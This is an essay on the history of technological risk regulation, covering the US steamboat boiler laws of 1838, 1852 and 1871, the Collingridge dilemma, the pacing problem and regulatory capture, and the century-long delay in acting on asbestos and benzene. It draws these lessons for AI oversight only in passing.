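# Telling the truth about technological risk: what the history of regulation suggests for AI oversight

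## What does it take to tell the truth about a technological risk?

Governments regulate technological risk by setting rules for machines, substances and services that can injure people, and by checking whether makers and operators follow them. Both depend on somebody finding out how dangerous a thing is and saying so, often against the interest of whoever sells it. An early American attempt ran into this difficulty at once. In 1838 the U.S. Congress, in its *Act to provide for the better security of the lives of passengers*, required steamboat owners to have their boilers inspected every six months. A federal judge appointed the inspectors when an owner applied, and the owner paid each of them five dollars, whatever they found. The fee did not reward a favourable report, but the inspectors were still paid by owners who needed their certificates to keep their licences.

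Four conditions must be met before a warning about a boiler, a drug, a reactor or a set of company accounts can protect anyone. Someone must look for the danger. The finding must leave the company. The public or a regulator must be able to judge it, which takes skill and a standard to compare it with. Someone must also have the power and the will to act. In its 1838 Act on boilers, Congress took more care over disclosure than over judgement. The owner had to post one copy of the boiler certificate in a conspicuous part of the boat and give another to the port official who issued licences. The inspector gave his opinion on whether the boiler was "sound and fit for use", but the Act included no test for him to apply and no figure for a safe pressure.

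In the histories of steamboats, industrial toxins, drugs, nuclear power, aviation and auditing, failures occurred at different stages. Makers of some industrial toxins had tested them and kept the results private, so further testing would have told them little. Sellers of medicines could for a long time go to market with little testing. Elsewhere the warning was public for years, but the officials who read it lacked the legal power to act or chose not to use it. A remedy for the wrong stage is wasted, as when a law protects whistleblowers but nobody inside the firm has tested for the risk.

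*Social Control of Technological Risks*, an article in the UCLA Law Review, divides the task more coarsely, into knowledge and control. Knowledge covers what the risks are, which activities affect them and how. Control combines technical competence, administrative capacity, legal authority and the ability to build political support. Putting looking, disclosing and judging together under knowledge hides an important difference between a society that is ignorant because nobody knows and one that is ignorant because the people who know are keeping quiet.

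### Lag, capacity, asymmetry and capture

Regulatory lag is the time between a technology's spread, or the first good evidence of its harm, and effective rules. Americans, for example, put millions of dirty cars on the road before they started to clean them up. The two starting points can be years apart. Chlorofluorocarbons were already in large-scale use when the chemists Molina and Rowland discovered, in the 1970s, how they destroy stratospheric ozone. Counting the lag from the first sale would mean blaming regulators for not acting on a danger that nobody knew about yet.

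Regulatory capacity is the staff, skill, money, access and legal power that a public body has to find out about a risk and act on it. Peter Marks, who ran the biologics centre of the US Food and Drug Administration, told the *New York Times* that his agency lacked the bandwidth to go after hundreds of "rogue" stem-cell clinics all at once. Technology Liberation Front (2018), a blog that favours light regulation, quotes him as evidence that old-style oversight cannot cope, but his remark could equally mean that the agency needed more staff. The law professor Cary Coglianese, writing for Competition Policy International, would probably read it that way, because he thinks regulators need better technology of their own but, above all, skilled people.

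Information asymmetry means the maker of a product knows more about its risks than buyers, the public or the regulator. A steamboat owner knew how old his boiler was but his passengers did not, which is presumably why Congress wanted the boiler's age on the certificate.

Regulatory capture occurs when a regulator comes to serve the industry it oversees instead of the public. A boiler inspector who passed worn plates to keep the owners' business would be a small example. Capture is easier to allege than to prove, because an official who agrees with a company may have seen good evidence. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026), an article in a Harvard law journal which argues that the law must not chase technology, lists capture among the hidden drawbacks of legislating early. That concern has some merit, because officials who write rules for a young industry have few people outside it to learn from.

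### The Collingridge dilemma

In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), David Collingridge, a British historian of science, gave the classic account of why control comes late. He wrote, "When change is easy, the need for it cannot be foreseen" (quoted in Edge's *What Is Your Favorite Deep, Elegant, or Beautiful Explanation*, 2012). By the time the need is apparent, he added, change has become expensive and slow.

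The dilemma arises because wide use of a technology produces both evidence of its effects and opposition to changing it. Early on, the technology is still changing shape, and many of its effects do not exist until firms have built it into products and sold it widely, and people have rearranged their habits around it. By then, it has owners, workers and customers who would lose from a change.

Much of Collingridge's work concerns remedies for the dilemma of control, but Genus and Stirling (2018), in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, find that scholars of responsible innovation cite the dilemma far more than they engage with the rest of his work. The best known remedy is corrigibility, a preference for technologies whose errors people can find and correct without great expense. He also advised keeping several technical options open, so that society does not come to depend on one, and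 making experts less dogmatic. A system of many small units is easier to change than one with a few very large units and specialised infrastructure. These measures limit the consequences of a mistake without requiring anyone to foresee the particular harm.

The dilemma doesn't hold in every case because, as *Social Control of Technological Risks* argues, a new technology need not bring a new kind of harm. A novel engine still burns fuel and emits pollutants that chemists understand. As the article puts it, "Even disruptive innovation does not disrupt the periodic table of the elements." The slowest and most bitter environmental disputes of the past half-century arose when scientists discovered that something familiar did damage in a way no one had known about, such as smog from car exhaust in the 1950s or ozone loss two decades later. On this view, a regulator learns more from asking whether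 anyone understands how a product could hurt people than from asking how new it is. The article also lists artificial intelligence among the hard cases in which one label covers many different activities, so a rule written for the label applies to too many of them or too few.

The word "known" in Collingridge's statement makes it sound as if nobody understands a technology's consequences early on. *What is the Collingridge dilemma*, by the think tank Demos Helsinki, adds that early consequences may be obscure to everyone or clear only to those closely involved in the development. The remedy is research if nobody understands the consequences, but disclosure if the developers do. In the second case, a regulator who waits for wide use to reveal the harm is waiting for information the developers could have provided.

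### The pacing problem

Thirty years after Collingridge, the American law professor Gary Marchant put more of the blame on the legal system. His chapter in Marchant, Allenby and Herkert's *The Growing Gap Between Emerging Technologies and Legal-Ethical Oversight* (2011) divides the pacing problem, as regulatory lag is also commonly called, into two parts. Legislators write rules for present conditions without providing for change, and the institutions that could revise those rules are slowing down.

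His textbook example of the static rule is American clean-air law. In 1990 Congress created a scale of increasingly onerous requirements for states that missed the federal ozone standard, and tied the scale to the standard then in force, 0.12 parts per million averaged over one hour. The same statute required the Environmental Protection Agency to review its standard every five years. When the agency changed both the level and the form of the standard in 1997, the scale no longer made sense, and extensive litigation followed.

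In describing the slowdown, Marchant writes that legislatures take up a subject when a disaster forces them to, then may leave it alone for decades. Agencies have to produce more and more analysis for a rule to survive in court, which lawyers call ossification. Courts follow precedent and move slowly on purpose. The appeal judges in the Microsoft antitrust case remarked that they were assessing conduct six years old, in an industry where six years seemed an eternity.

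The Delaney Clause shows best how this differs from Collingridge's problem. In 1958 Congress banned any food additive that tests found to cause cancer in animals. Scientists soon had reason to think that at least half of all chemicals could do so at very high doses, and that almost every additive and most natural foods contained traces of potential carcinogens. Regulators tried to exempt the trivial risks, but the courts repeatedly refused to let them, and Congress updated the statute only in 1996. The problem lasted for decades because the people who understood it lacked the power to fix it and Congress did not act, not because of ignorance. The rule was also too strict, which shows that lag does not always favour industry.

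Marchant has better evidence that the gap between technology and law exists than that it is growing. For technology, he cites counts, such as the number of DNA sequences in the public database GenBank, which rose from 606 in 1982 to more than 108 million in 2009. That increase doesn't measure how many hazards there are. For law, he offers episodes, which he calls anecdotal, and many quotations from specialists who feel that regulators are falling behind. He concedes that scholars dispute the extent of ossification. He doesn't have a series of lags, measured in the same way for the technologies of 1850, 1950 and 2000, that would settle whether legislators are slower now, relative to what they face, than they were with steamboats.

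He sees two solutions, slowing the technology or speeding up the law, but thinks slowing the technology is "highly unlikely" where it has economic or military value. His proposals for speeding up the law include statutes that expire on a fixed date, mandatory periodic reviews and independent bodies with authority to adjust policy. He also grants that delay is sometimes wise.

### The objection that the state was there first

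Some scholars reject the idea that lawmakers are racing to catch up with technology. Tess Doezema and Nina Frahm (2023), in The New Atlantis' *How the State Built This AI Moment*, call this idea the "law-lag narrative", a term they borrow from the social scientist Sheila Jasanoff. It goes back at least to the economist Thorstein Veblen in the early twentieth century. Doezema and Frahm think it misdescribes events, and use AI as their example. Governments have published AI strategies since at least 2017, paid for research and in some countries granted tax breaks. In May 2023 the US National Science Foundation announced $140 million for seven new institutes. At least 26 of the 52 members of the European Union's expert group on AI had ties to large technology companies. Those ties are evidence of access rather than regulatory capture, but they make it harder to believe that the technology took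 officials by surprise.

In 1975 molecular biologists met at Asilomar in California to agree on precautions for recombinant DNA, the technique of splicing genetic material from different sources. According to Issues in Science and Technology's *CRISPR Democracy*, they considered only the risk they knew how to handle, that a dangerous organism might escape from a laboratory. They excluded biosecurity and ethics from the agenda. They also left out the deliberate release of modified organisms, which they felt unable to assess and which later became the subject of the dispute over genetically modified crops. The Reagan administration then chose to regulate the products of genetic engineering under existing laws and not to regulate the process. Because this was a decision, it would be misleading to describe the result as regulation lagging behind technology.

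The objection is right that an absence of rules is often a policy, and that one can ask for the reasons behind it. It is also right that a government may sponsor the technology it oversees, which gives it a stake in good news, and that capable people can search hard for risks and still miss them if they look only within their own expertise. But the regulatory lag is still real. A government can finance a technology for twenty years and still have no inspector who understands it and no usable rule when evidence of harm arrives, because grants to research institutes do not supply a regulator with engineers. Sponsorship may even lengthen the delay, since the ministry that announced the programme will be reluctant to announce its dangers.

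### What a list of disasters cannot show

Most of these arguments rest on historical cases, and failures are better recorded than successes. A boiler that bursts leaves an inquest, newspaper reports and perhaps a statute, while one that an inspector condemned in time leaves a line in a ledger. If, as Marchant says, it often takes a crisis to make legislatures act, then a history organized around laws will also be organized around disasters. Bennett Moses (2007), in *Recurring Dilemmas*, observes that not every technology generates litigation and legal scholarship, and the ones that the law absorbed without trouble are easy to forget. To calculate how often institutions fail, we need to know how many times they could have failed as well as how many times they did. A list of ten failures doesn't show whether there were twenty such occasions or twenty thousand.

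*Bursting Boilers and the Federal Power Redux*, an econometric study of explosions, deaths and traffic on the western rivers, found that steamboat boilers had been getting steadily safer, per person and mile travelled, from the beginning. The danger to each traveller could therefore fall even while newspapers were full of reports of explosions.

Nuclear power, which Collingridge considered the strongest example of his dilemma, has a similar history. *Social Control of Technological Risks* puts the projected radiation deaths from the accidents at Three Mile Island in 1979 and Fukushima in 2011 at about zero, though the Fukushima evacuation killed roughly fifty old and sick people. Chernobyl killed about 35 people shortly after the 1986 accident and is projected to cause about 4,000 later cancer deaths. Coal-fired power stations killed an estimated 13,200 people through respiratory illness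 in the United States in 2010 alone, but there was no single event for people to remember. These numbers do not prove that nuclear regulators did their work well. The article acknowledges that a few decades may be too short to judge the risk of rare catastrophes, and a good record over a short period could be due to luck rather than good management.

The record is also biased in the opposite direction, because it omits the most complete failures to look for harm and disclose it, as well as the quiet successes. If nobody looked for a harm, or a company kept its findings to itself, there is no case to study. The existing cases can still show, step by step, how a particular arrangement broke down, and whether the same firms and officials behaved differently after a change in the rules or in who paid them.

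## Did the first technology safety law work?

Congress regulated American steamboats in 1838, 1852 and 1871, and changed the inspectors' pay, tests and supervision between laws, so their effects can be compared. The 1838 Act was the first federal safety regulation, and economists have found no effect on explosions. The 1852 Act probably did prevent explosions, though the evidence is weaker than its headline figure suggests.

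The danger was plain long before either Act. On 9 June 1816, a boiler on the *Washington* burst near Marietta, Ohio, and threw scalding water over most of the crew. Invention & Technology's *The Future Of An Explosion* counts 185 steamboats that blew up on western rivers over the next three decades, and 45 in the rest of the country. A committee of Philadelphia's city council proposed a pressure test for boilers and a second safety valve, locked so that the crew could not tamper with it. The magazine dates this proposal to 1817, but Bernhardt's *The Practical Engineers' Rebellion* (2008) dates it to 1824. Even counting from 1824, Congress took more than a quarter of a century to adopt the test. Alabama passed an inspection law in 1826 and other states followed, but these laws had little effect on boats that crossed state lines.

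### Why boilers burst at the dock

A large western steamboat carried up to seven boilers side by side. Each was a wrought-iron cylinder about 32 feet long, with walls a quarter of an inch thick. Two flues, tubes that carried hot gas from the fire, ran through the water inside. The water kept the flues cool enough to hold their strength, but according to Bernhardt, it covered them by only about an inch, compared with about 14 inches in a locomotive.

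Explosions happened overwhelmingly at or near docks. *Bursting Boilers and the Federal Power Redux*, by the economists Richard Langlois, David Denault and Samson Kimenyi, explains why. Captains kept the fires burning while passengers and freight came aboard, because raising steam again at every landing would have taken time. But the pump that supplied the boilers ran off the main drive shaft, so when the engine stopped, water boiled away without being replaced. Once the level dropped below the top of the flues, the fire heated bare iron until it was too weak to withstand the steam. The "doctor pump" solved this problem because it could feed the boilers while the boat stood still, but it came into wide use only in the years just before 1852.

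Crews also ran their boilers at high pressure. Early engines ran at 50 to 125 pounds per square inch, and by the mid-1850s pressures exceeded 200. Racing was one reason, but a better one was that a boat that lacked power in a fast current could strike the shore or another vessel. Bernhardt notes that such collisions had drowned many more passengers than boilers had killed, so an engineer who disabled a safety valve may have thought he was making the trip safer.

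### What the Franklin Institute disproved

In February 1830 the steamboat *Helen McGregor* exploded at Memphis and killed perhaps sixty people. The House asked the Treasury Secretary, Samuel Ingham, to investigate. He sent two men to question steamboat owners and officers, who refused to help and said explosions were none of the government's business. Ingham then read in a newspaper that the Franklin Institute, a Philadelphia society for the mechanical arts, was studying the problem. According to Invention & Technology, the Institute had given up the idea of experiments for lack of money. Ingham agreed to pay for a programme costing about $1,500, in what historians consider the first federal grant for scientific research.

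Between 1831 and 1836 a team under Alexander Dallas Bache, a professor of natural philosophy, tested the popular theories of boiler explosions on a small glass boiler and an iron one three feet long. The team showed that water did not decompose inside an overheated boiler, which ruled out the theory that hydrogen from the water caused the explosions. When the team injected water into a boiler full of hot, dry steam, the pressure fell, and the more water they added the further it fell. This was evidence against the theory that water striking red-hot metal flashed into steam violently enough to burst the boiler. The team also blew up boilers in a quarry outside Philadelphia by raising the pressure gradually, which disproved the rivermen's belief that only a sudden jump in pressure could cause an explosion.

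These mistakes were dangerous because an engineer who feared the flash might not add water when it ran low, and one who feared only sudden surges might ignore a slow rise. A second team, led by the chemist Walter Johnson, measured how heat weakened iron and copper. The Institute then recommended inspections, minimum standards for equipment and crews, and penalties.

The report's findings were slow to reach the people who ran boilers. Apart from instalments in the Institute's journal, the report appeared in only 500 copies. In 1849 the Commissioner of Patents, Edmund Burke, issued 10,000 copies of a new report that included long abstracts of it. Langlois and colleagues call that year arguably a watershed in popular understanding, but a large print run doesn't prove that many people read it. In December 1850 the *Knoxville* blew up at a New Orleans wharf. Bernhardt quotes a captain who saw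 the explosion and wrote that the boat's engineer had declined that same day to buy a pamphlet on explosions because he understood his business. The pamphlet's author was also promoting his own safety device, so the engineer may have had some reason to be suspicious.

### The three Acts compared

The Senate passed a safety bill in January 1838, but the House resisted it until the *Moselle* exploded near Cincinnati on 25 April and killed about 150 people. The bill became law in July. Congress replaced the Act's inspection system for passenger boats in 1852 and rewrote the law again in 1871.

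| | 1838 | 1852 | 1871 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who appointed inspectors | A federal district judge, when an owner applied | The customs collector, district judge and supervising inspector, with Treasury approval | The same officials, but only with the supervising inspector's consent |
| Who paid them | The owner, $5 per inspection | The Treasury, by salary | The Treasury, by salary |
| What test they applied | None specified | A yearly water-pressure test | A yearly water-pressure test, plus locked registers of excess steam |
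| Who supervised them | Nobody | Nine regional supervising inspectors | Regional supervisors under a national inspector-general |

Langlois and colleagues describe inspections under the first Act as often perfunctory or fraudulent. Even a careful inspector could learn almost nothing from looking at a boiler unless he also put it under pressure. *Boiler Wrecks, Tainted Meat, and Other Red Flags*, a 2026 law review note, points out that the judges who chose inspectors were not experts on steamboats. The judges also could not appoint anyone with an interest in making engines or boilers, which ruled out many of the experts.

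In 1838 the U.S. Congress tried to prevent steamboat explosions at the dock. It required captains to open the safety valve whenever the boat stopped or face a $200 penalty. Opening the valve kept the pressure down, but it didn't refill the boiler, and the escaping steam carried water away. Congress also made an explosion sufficient evidence of negligence unless the owner could rebut it. Few victims sued, partly because many owners were too poor to pay damages.

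In 1852 the U.S. Congress required inspectors to test each boiler by filling it with water and pumping up the pressure, to one and a half times the working pressure for the high-pressure boilers that western boats used. Inspectors no longer had to rely on their opinion of the iron. Water hardly compresses, so a boiler that fails such a test leaks or splits without exploding. Captains had to have a supply of water for the boilers whether or not the boat was moving, which was the right remedy for the dock problem, and an engineer who let the level fall too low faced a fine of $100.

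Under the Act, owners still paid between $20 and $35 a year for inspection, depending on the size of the boat, although Langlois and colleagues write that the government took over the cost. Owners paid the money to the customs office, and the Treasury paid each inspector a fixed salary, from $200 in Vermont to $2,000 in New York and New Orleans. An inspector who took any other fee lost his post. Owners therefore no longer controlled inspectors' income. Economists have since tested this arrangement by experiment in another industry.

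Congress also made it harder for owners to look for a lenient inspector. If one board refused a boat its certificate, no other board could inspect it until the owner had fixed the defects. Customs officers sent one another the names of boats whose owners neglected repairs. Licensed engineers and pilots, who knew the machinery best, had to point out defects to the inspectors or lose their licences.

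Western owners favoured government inspection and also pressed for engineers to be licensed. Langlois and colleagues suggest that licensing may have stopped owners from undercutting one another by hiring cheap, unqualified men. The owners also got something in return: Congress dropped the 1838 rule that treated an explosion as evidence of negligence.

### Did explosions fall?

Langlois, Denault and Kimenyi compiled yearly estimates of explosions, deaths and traffic on the western rivers for 1825 to 1860. Their figures imply four explosions in 1825, when passengers and crews travelled a combined total of about 50 million miles, and six in 1860, when they travelled nearly 2.8 billion. Most of the improvement came before the second Act. The rate fell by 93 per cent between 1825 and 1851, from 0.0795 explosions per million person-miles to 0.0056.

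To separate the effect of the law from this trend, they estimated an equation of the following form:

ln(explosion rate) = a + b × year + c × ln(age of fleet) + d × ln(people per boat) + e × law

The last variable is zero up to 1852 and one from 1853. Its coefficient was −1.049, and since e to the power of −1.049 is 0.35, the explosion rate was about 65 per cent lower than expected from the trend, crowding and age of the boats. A similar variable for the 1838 Act was never statistically significant, and the published results omit it.

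The drop in explosions after the 1838 Act is weak evidence that it worked. Explosions fell from 14 in 1838 to seven in 1839, despite heavier traffic, but the number was back to 11 by 1842, and the rate had varied more than this before there was any federal law. A document sent to the U.S. Congress soon after 1839 granted that the Act had helped "in some degree", but complained of 41 accidents of all kinds on western waters that year.

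The change after 1852 lasted longer. Explosions fell from 16 in 1852 to five in 1853, the first year in which the new Act applied on the western rivers. Langlois and colleagues projected the earlier pattern forward to estimate what would have happened without the Act. For 1853 they projected 0.00950 explosions per million person-miles, and the actual rate was 0.00218, or 77 per cent lower. For 1860 they projected 0.00373, and the actual rate was 0.00216, or 42 per cent lower. Multiplying the yearly rates by their traffic estimates gives 47 explosions in the eight years after the Act, compared with about 131 in the projection. The gap between the actual and projected rates narrowed over the period, so on this estimate the law partly brought forward improvements that owners and builders would have made later.

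In 1966 the historian John Burke had argued that an unregulated market failed, the public protested at the deaths, and scientists and engineers helped to bring about increasingly enlightened federal rules. The falling rate before 1852 is good evidence against his claim that the market failed. Langlois and his colleagues attribute the fall to many small improvements by craftsmen and to changes in ownership, since a single owner has more reason to supervise a crew than one of six partners does. The ownership explanation doesn't fit the early years, because the share of boats with five or more owners rose from 24 per cent in 1830 to 32 per cent in 1840, before falling to 14 per cent in 1860. And an industry can improve steadily while still neglecting useful precautions. If the projection is roughly right, methods that a city committee had recommended decades before could have prevented more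 than eighty explosions in eight years.

The projection may not be reliable. The paper is a first draft from 1994, with only eight years of data after the law. When the economists moved the date of the supposed break to 1854 or 1856, they still found a significant but smaller effect, so the data do not tie the change firmly to the Act. Two of their tables give different explosion rates for 1854 and 1856. They also tested whether the whole pattern changed after the law and reported a statistic of 5.31, well above the threshold of 2.71. Recalculated from their printed figures, the statistic is about 3.9, which is still above the threshold. The result for deaths is less certain than the one for explosions. Bernhardt reports that Denault, in his own dissertation a year earlier, could not show that the inspection service had reduced the rate of deaths and injuries.

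The most serious difficulty in crediting the Act is that doctor pumps, better water gauges and wrought-iron boiler ends were spreading at about the same time, and any of them could have reduced explosions without an inspector. But new equipment usually spreads over several years, whereas explosions fell by two-thirds in one year, which looks more like the result of inspectors finding and condemning weak boilers. The Act may also have sped up the adoption of this equipment, since it required gauges and a water supply that worked at the dock. One year's fall can be luck, but the rate stayed below its lowest pre-Act level in every later year up to 1860.

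Langlois and his colleagues suggest that federal research may have done more for safety than federal regulation did. This is possible, since engineers were so confused about what caused explosions, but their regressions do not measure it. The regressions show no significant break at 1850, just after the 10,000 copies came out, but knowledge that spread slowly would show up in the trend rather than as a break.

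### The *Sultana* and the need for supervision

Enforcement of the 1852 Act was uneven from the start. Scientific American's *Steamboat Inspectors* complained that the New York inspectors were not strict enough with owners. The Act allowed a new boiler of standard size a working pressure of 110 pounds per square inch. Bernhardt gives the legal limit as 150 and finds that inspectors were content if they could keep engineers to 170.

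On 27 April 1865 the *Sultana* exploded near Memphis with more than 2,400 people aboard, most of them Union soldiers returning from Confederate prisons. Probably more than 1,700 died, making it the deadliest maritime disaster in American history. *Boiler Wrecks, Tainted Meat, and Other Red Flags* recounts that a boilermaker at first refused to patch the boat's damaged boiler without a more extensive repair, but gave in to pressure from the crew. The men in charge ignored warnings that the boat was dangerously overloaded.

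So people had looked for the danger, found it and spoken up. The rules were also adequate, since inspectors could order repairs and limit passenger numbers on some routes, and the boat's own engineers had to report defects. But nobody with authority stopped the boat from leaving. The law review note blames corruption and fragmented enforcement, in which each local board applied the national rules as it saw fit. The nine supervising inspectors could report a negligent board to the Treasury Secretary, who could dismiss its members, but they had no full-time chief and each had a large territory to watch. However, a single wartime disaster, on a boat crowded with soldiers under a corrupt contracting system, is a poor guide to how inspectors normally behaved.

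Six years later, U.S. Congress' *An Act to provide for the better Security of Life* (1871) tightened supervision by removing local inspectors who lacked the required qualifications and giving supervising inspectors a veto over new ones. It also required registers, locked away from the crew, that recorded every excess of steam pressure and the highest pressure reached. An inspector who came aboard months later could therefore find out whether the engineer had exceeded the limit. A national inspector-general, on a salary of $3,500 under U.S. Congress' *Title 52 Steam Vessels*, was responsible for making the system work the same way everywhere. The Langlois figures end in 1860, so they cannot show whether these changes reduced explosions any further.

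Central direction had its own risks, as the Treasury had already shown with the Evans safety guard. Its inventor wrote the pamphlet that the *Knoxville*'s engineer turned down. The guard used a metal alloy that melted when a boiler overheated, and officials in Washington thought it would protect passengers from careless engineers. By 1855 the Treasury had put it on hundreds of boats. Bernhardt concludes that it apparently did not work well, and the engineers called it "humbug". Many inspectors were former engineers, and by the early 1860s they had quietly dropped it. A stronger head office would have spread the water-pressure test more evenly, but it might also have kept the safety guard in use longer.

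### Insurers and the engineers' code

The year after the *Sultana* exploded, businessmen in Connecticut founded the Hartford Steam Boiler Inspection and Insurance Company, which inspected the boilers it insured. The inspectors of 1838 had earned the same five dollars whether or not a boiler later burst, but if a Hartford inspector passed a bad boiler, his employer had to pay for the damage. The company therefore had a reason to inspect carefully, keep records of what failed and refuse to insure owners who would not make repairs.

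Insurers had an incentive to prevent only the losses their policies covered. An insurer that covers the building and the machinery has less reason to prevent injuries to people nearby, and it can sometimes charge a higher premium instead of insisting on a repair. Owners who bought no insurance also avoided the insurer's inspection, so their equipment went uninspected unless a public inspector came.

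Private inspectors needed a standard as much as public ones did. The American Society of Mechanical Engineers, a professional body, supplied one in its boiler code of 1914, published in 1915. The code specified how thick the plates should be, how to join them and what pressure a given boiler could safely carry. The society could not enforce it, but states and cities could adopt it as law, and a manufacturer could then build to one standard that satisfied all of them.

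## How long do warnings go unheeded, and who has acted early?

Britain banned asbestos in 1999, 101 years after a government inspector reported that its dust was injuring factory workers. Asbestos is a fibrous mineral that resists fire, and manufacturers put it in insulation, textiles and brake linings. It kills people decades after they breathe it in, which is one of several reasons governments took so long to act. Governments have sometimes moved much faster. Gene splicing, embryo research and the chemicals that destroy ozone all came under some control within three to thirteen years of the first warning or the first success.

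### Asbestos from the first report to the ban

Lucy Deane, one of Britain's first women factory inspectors, listed asbestos work as one of four dangerous dusty trades in her report for 1898. Doctors had already attributed lung injuries to it, and the government's medical inspector had found sharp, jagged particles in the dust under a microscope. Gee and Greenberg, in *Asbestos*, a chapter of the European Environment Agency's *Late lessons from early warnings* (2001), point out that her report and two similar ones in 1909 and 1910 circulated widely among politicians. Nobody acted on the reports, although they were never refuted.

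In 1899 Montague Murray, a London hospital doctor, saw a patient who had worked with asbestos for fourteen years. The man said that of the ten people in the carding room when he started, he was the only one still alive. Murray told this to a government inquiry into industrial diseases in 1906, but added that factories were now said to take considerable trouble over dust. The inquiry left asbestos off its list of causes, and no official checked whether the other nine had died. Also in 1906, a French factory inspector reported about 50 deaths among women who worked in asbestos textiles, but the report had little effect.

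Britain's Factory Department looked into asbestos twice in the 1910s but decided it had too little evidence to go further. By 1918, insurers in the United States and Canada were refusing to cover asbestos workers. Unlike the Factory Department, the insurers would have lost money by waiting for proof.

Nellie Kershaw, who spun asbestos yarn in Rochdale, died in 1924 at the age of 33, and a pathologist found asbestos fibres in her scarred lungs. Her doctor said he saw ten to twelve such cases a year. After further reports in medical journals, the government had two of its inspectors, Merewether and Price, carry out the first health study of asbestos workers. They examined 363 people and reported in 1930 that a quarter had asbestosis, the scarring caused by the dust. The figure was 66 per cent among those with 20 years or more in the job and zero among those with less than four. The inspectors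 saw only people still well enough to work, so the true figures were probably higher.

In 1931 the government issued the world's first rules on asbestos dust, along with medical checks and compensation. The rules covered parts of the manufacturing process but not the insulation workers who handled the finished product. There were only two prosecutions up to 1968.

Meanwhile, doctors were finding cancer in people exposed to asbestos. Germany began to compensate asbestos workers for lung cancer in 1943. In 1955 the epidemiologist Richard Doll found that Rochdale workers with at least 20 years' exposure had ten times the expected risk of lung cancer. In 1960 a South African team linked asbestos to mesothelioma, a cancer of the lining of the chest or abdomen. Of the team's 47 patients, 45 had been exposed to asbestos, including some who had only played on mine dumps as children, and a few months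 of exposure seemed to be enough to cause the disease.

In 1969, new British rules limited asbestos in factory air to two million fibres per cubic metre, a limit set without considering cancer. The epidemiologist Julian Peto later told a government committee that one worker in ten would get asbestosis under that standard. The committee recommended tighter limits in 1979, but ministers implemented its recommendations only after Yorkshire Television showed a film in 1982 about Alice Jefferson, a 47-year-old who had contracted mesothelioma after a few months in an asbestos plant. France banned all asbestos in 1997, and Britain and the European Union followed. In the United States, an appeals court overturned most of a 1989 ban two years later, and the Environmental Protection Agency did not ban chrysotile, the last type still in use there, until 2024.

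Indifference was only part of the reason for the delay. Asbestos insulation prevented deaths from fire, and in 1967 the *Lancet* argued that it could save more lives than it endangered. But Gee and Greenberg note that American oil refineries were already using mineral wool in the 1940s, and that substitutes existed for most uses by the 1970s. A study for Greenpeace Netherlands estimated that a Dutch ban in 1965, instead of 1993, would have spared about 34,000 of the 52,600 victims expected up to 2030. Greenpeace had an interest in a high estimate, but even half that number would mean about 17,000 victims of the 28-year delay.

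### Where the count starts and ends

The European Environment Agency asked the specialists who wrote its case studies to identify the early warnings themselves. It also asked them to judge past decisions by the "spirit of the times", according to edie's *Precautionary principle important for decision-makers, new research shows*. This is hard because a historian who knows that asbestos killed people will search old reports for asbestos, while an official in 1898 could not tell which of that year's warnings would turn out to be right.

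Three other hazards in the Agency's 2001 volume make useful comparisons. Benzene is a solvent that damages bone marrow and causes leukaemia. Polychlorinated biphenyls (PCBs) are industrial chemicals that build up in animals and people. Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) are refrigerants and spray-can gases that destroy ozone. Each count in the table starts with the first published evidence of harm or, for CFCs, the first published explanation of how they could do harm. The table has two end dates for each hazard because the first binding rule was often weak.

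| Hazard | First warning | First binding rule | Ban or much stricter rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asbestos, Britain | 1898, inspector's report | 1931, dust rules (33 years) | 1999, ban (101 years) |
| Benzene, United States | 1897, cases in Sweden and France | 1971, federal limit of 10 parts per million (74 years) | 1987, limit of 1 part per million (90 years) |
| PCBs, Europe | 1930s, evidence of poisoning | 1970s, Swedish restrictions (about 40 years) | 1996, EU directive to eliminate them (about 60 years) |
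| CFCs, worldwide | 1974, ozone hypothesis | 1978, US ban on most spray-can uses (4 years) | 1987, Montreal Protocol (13 years) |

Other dates are just as defensible. Newman Taylor's *The Asbestos Story* dates public awareness of the hazard from Nellie Kershaw's death, which would make the lag before the first rules seven years instead of 33. The British ban came 39 years after the South African paper on mesothelioma. For benzene, the lag is only ten years if counted from 1977, when the first study to follow a group of benzene workers found five to ten times the normal risk of leukaemia.

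People went on using asbestos for a century after a competent observer had said it was harmful. Officials ignored good evidence of cancer for a shorter time, because no such evidence existed until the 1930s. Ending the count in 1931 would understate the delay, because hardly anyone enforced the rules made that year.

### Why the warnings had so little effect

Mesothelioma appears on average about 40 years after first exposure to asbestos, and lung cancer after 20 to 25. During those years factories usually become cleaner. When the deaths come, the owner can truthfully say that they reflect old conditions, and nobody will know for decades whether the new conditions are safe. Gee and Greenberg call this the "latency lacuna". Murray's remark to the 1906 inquiry is an early example. Another study of Rochdale workers, presented at a conference in 1964, suggested that the special dangers of the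 job might be gone, though few of the people who had worked only in the cleaner factory had done so long enough to develop cancer.

Survivors also gave a false impression of safety. Workers at British asbestos plants in the 1980s pointed to the healthy pensioners at the annual party, overlooking those who had died of asbestosis. Deane had recognized this problem in 1898, when she wrote that every unhealthy trade has some old workers who appear to thrive, and that only comparative death statistics would settle the matter. She didn't have the time or the opportunity to collect them.

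Proof was hard to get, and the people harmed, or those acting for them, usually had to supply it. When the American doctor Irving Selikoff wanted to study asbestos workers in the 1960s, he could not get the company's records and had to use the trade union's. Of the 392 insulation workers he examined with at least 20 years' exposure, 339 had asbestosis. Even so, the excess of lung cancer became statistically clear only after 25 years of follow-up. A study that follows a few hundred people for ten years will probably find no excess even if the substance is deadly, and officials can easily mistake this for evidence of safety. The European Environment Agency's *More or less precaution?* criticises scientists who wait for very strong evidence before they accept that an exposure causes harm.

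Benzene shows how a legal demand for proof can delay protection for workers. In 1977 the US Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) issued an emergency limit of 1 part per million. The American Petroleum Institute, the oil industry's trade association, challenged it in court, arguing that nobody had shown extra leukaemia below the existing limit of 10 parts per million. Judges blocked the emergency limit and then the permanent one. In 1980 the Supreme Court ruled that OSHA must first find a significant risk, preferably in numbers, and suggested that a one-in-a-thousand chance of death might qualify. OSHA reissued the limit in 1987, although it estimated that ten in every thousand workers would still die of leukaemia after a working lifetime at that level.

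Infante reports in *Benzene* that the ten-year delay would eventually cause an estimated 198 extra deaths from leukaemia and 77 from multiple myeloma, another cancer. He is not a neutral judge, since he led the 1977 study and helped make the estimate, which also depends on OSHA's own model of the risk. The Court had some reason to demand that OSHA estimate the risk, because an agency that didn't have to do so could impose large costs to remove a tiny one. But OSHA could meet that demand only because so many benzene workers had already fallen ill, and a regulator of a new substance would have no such data.

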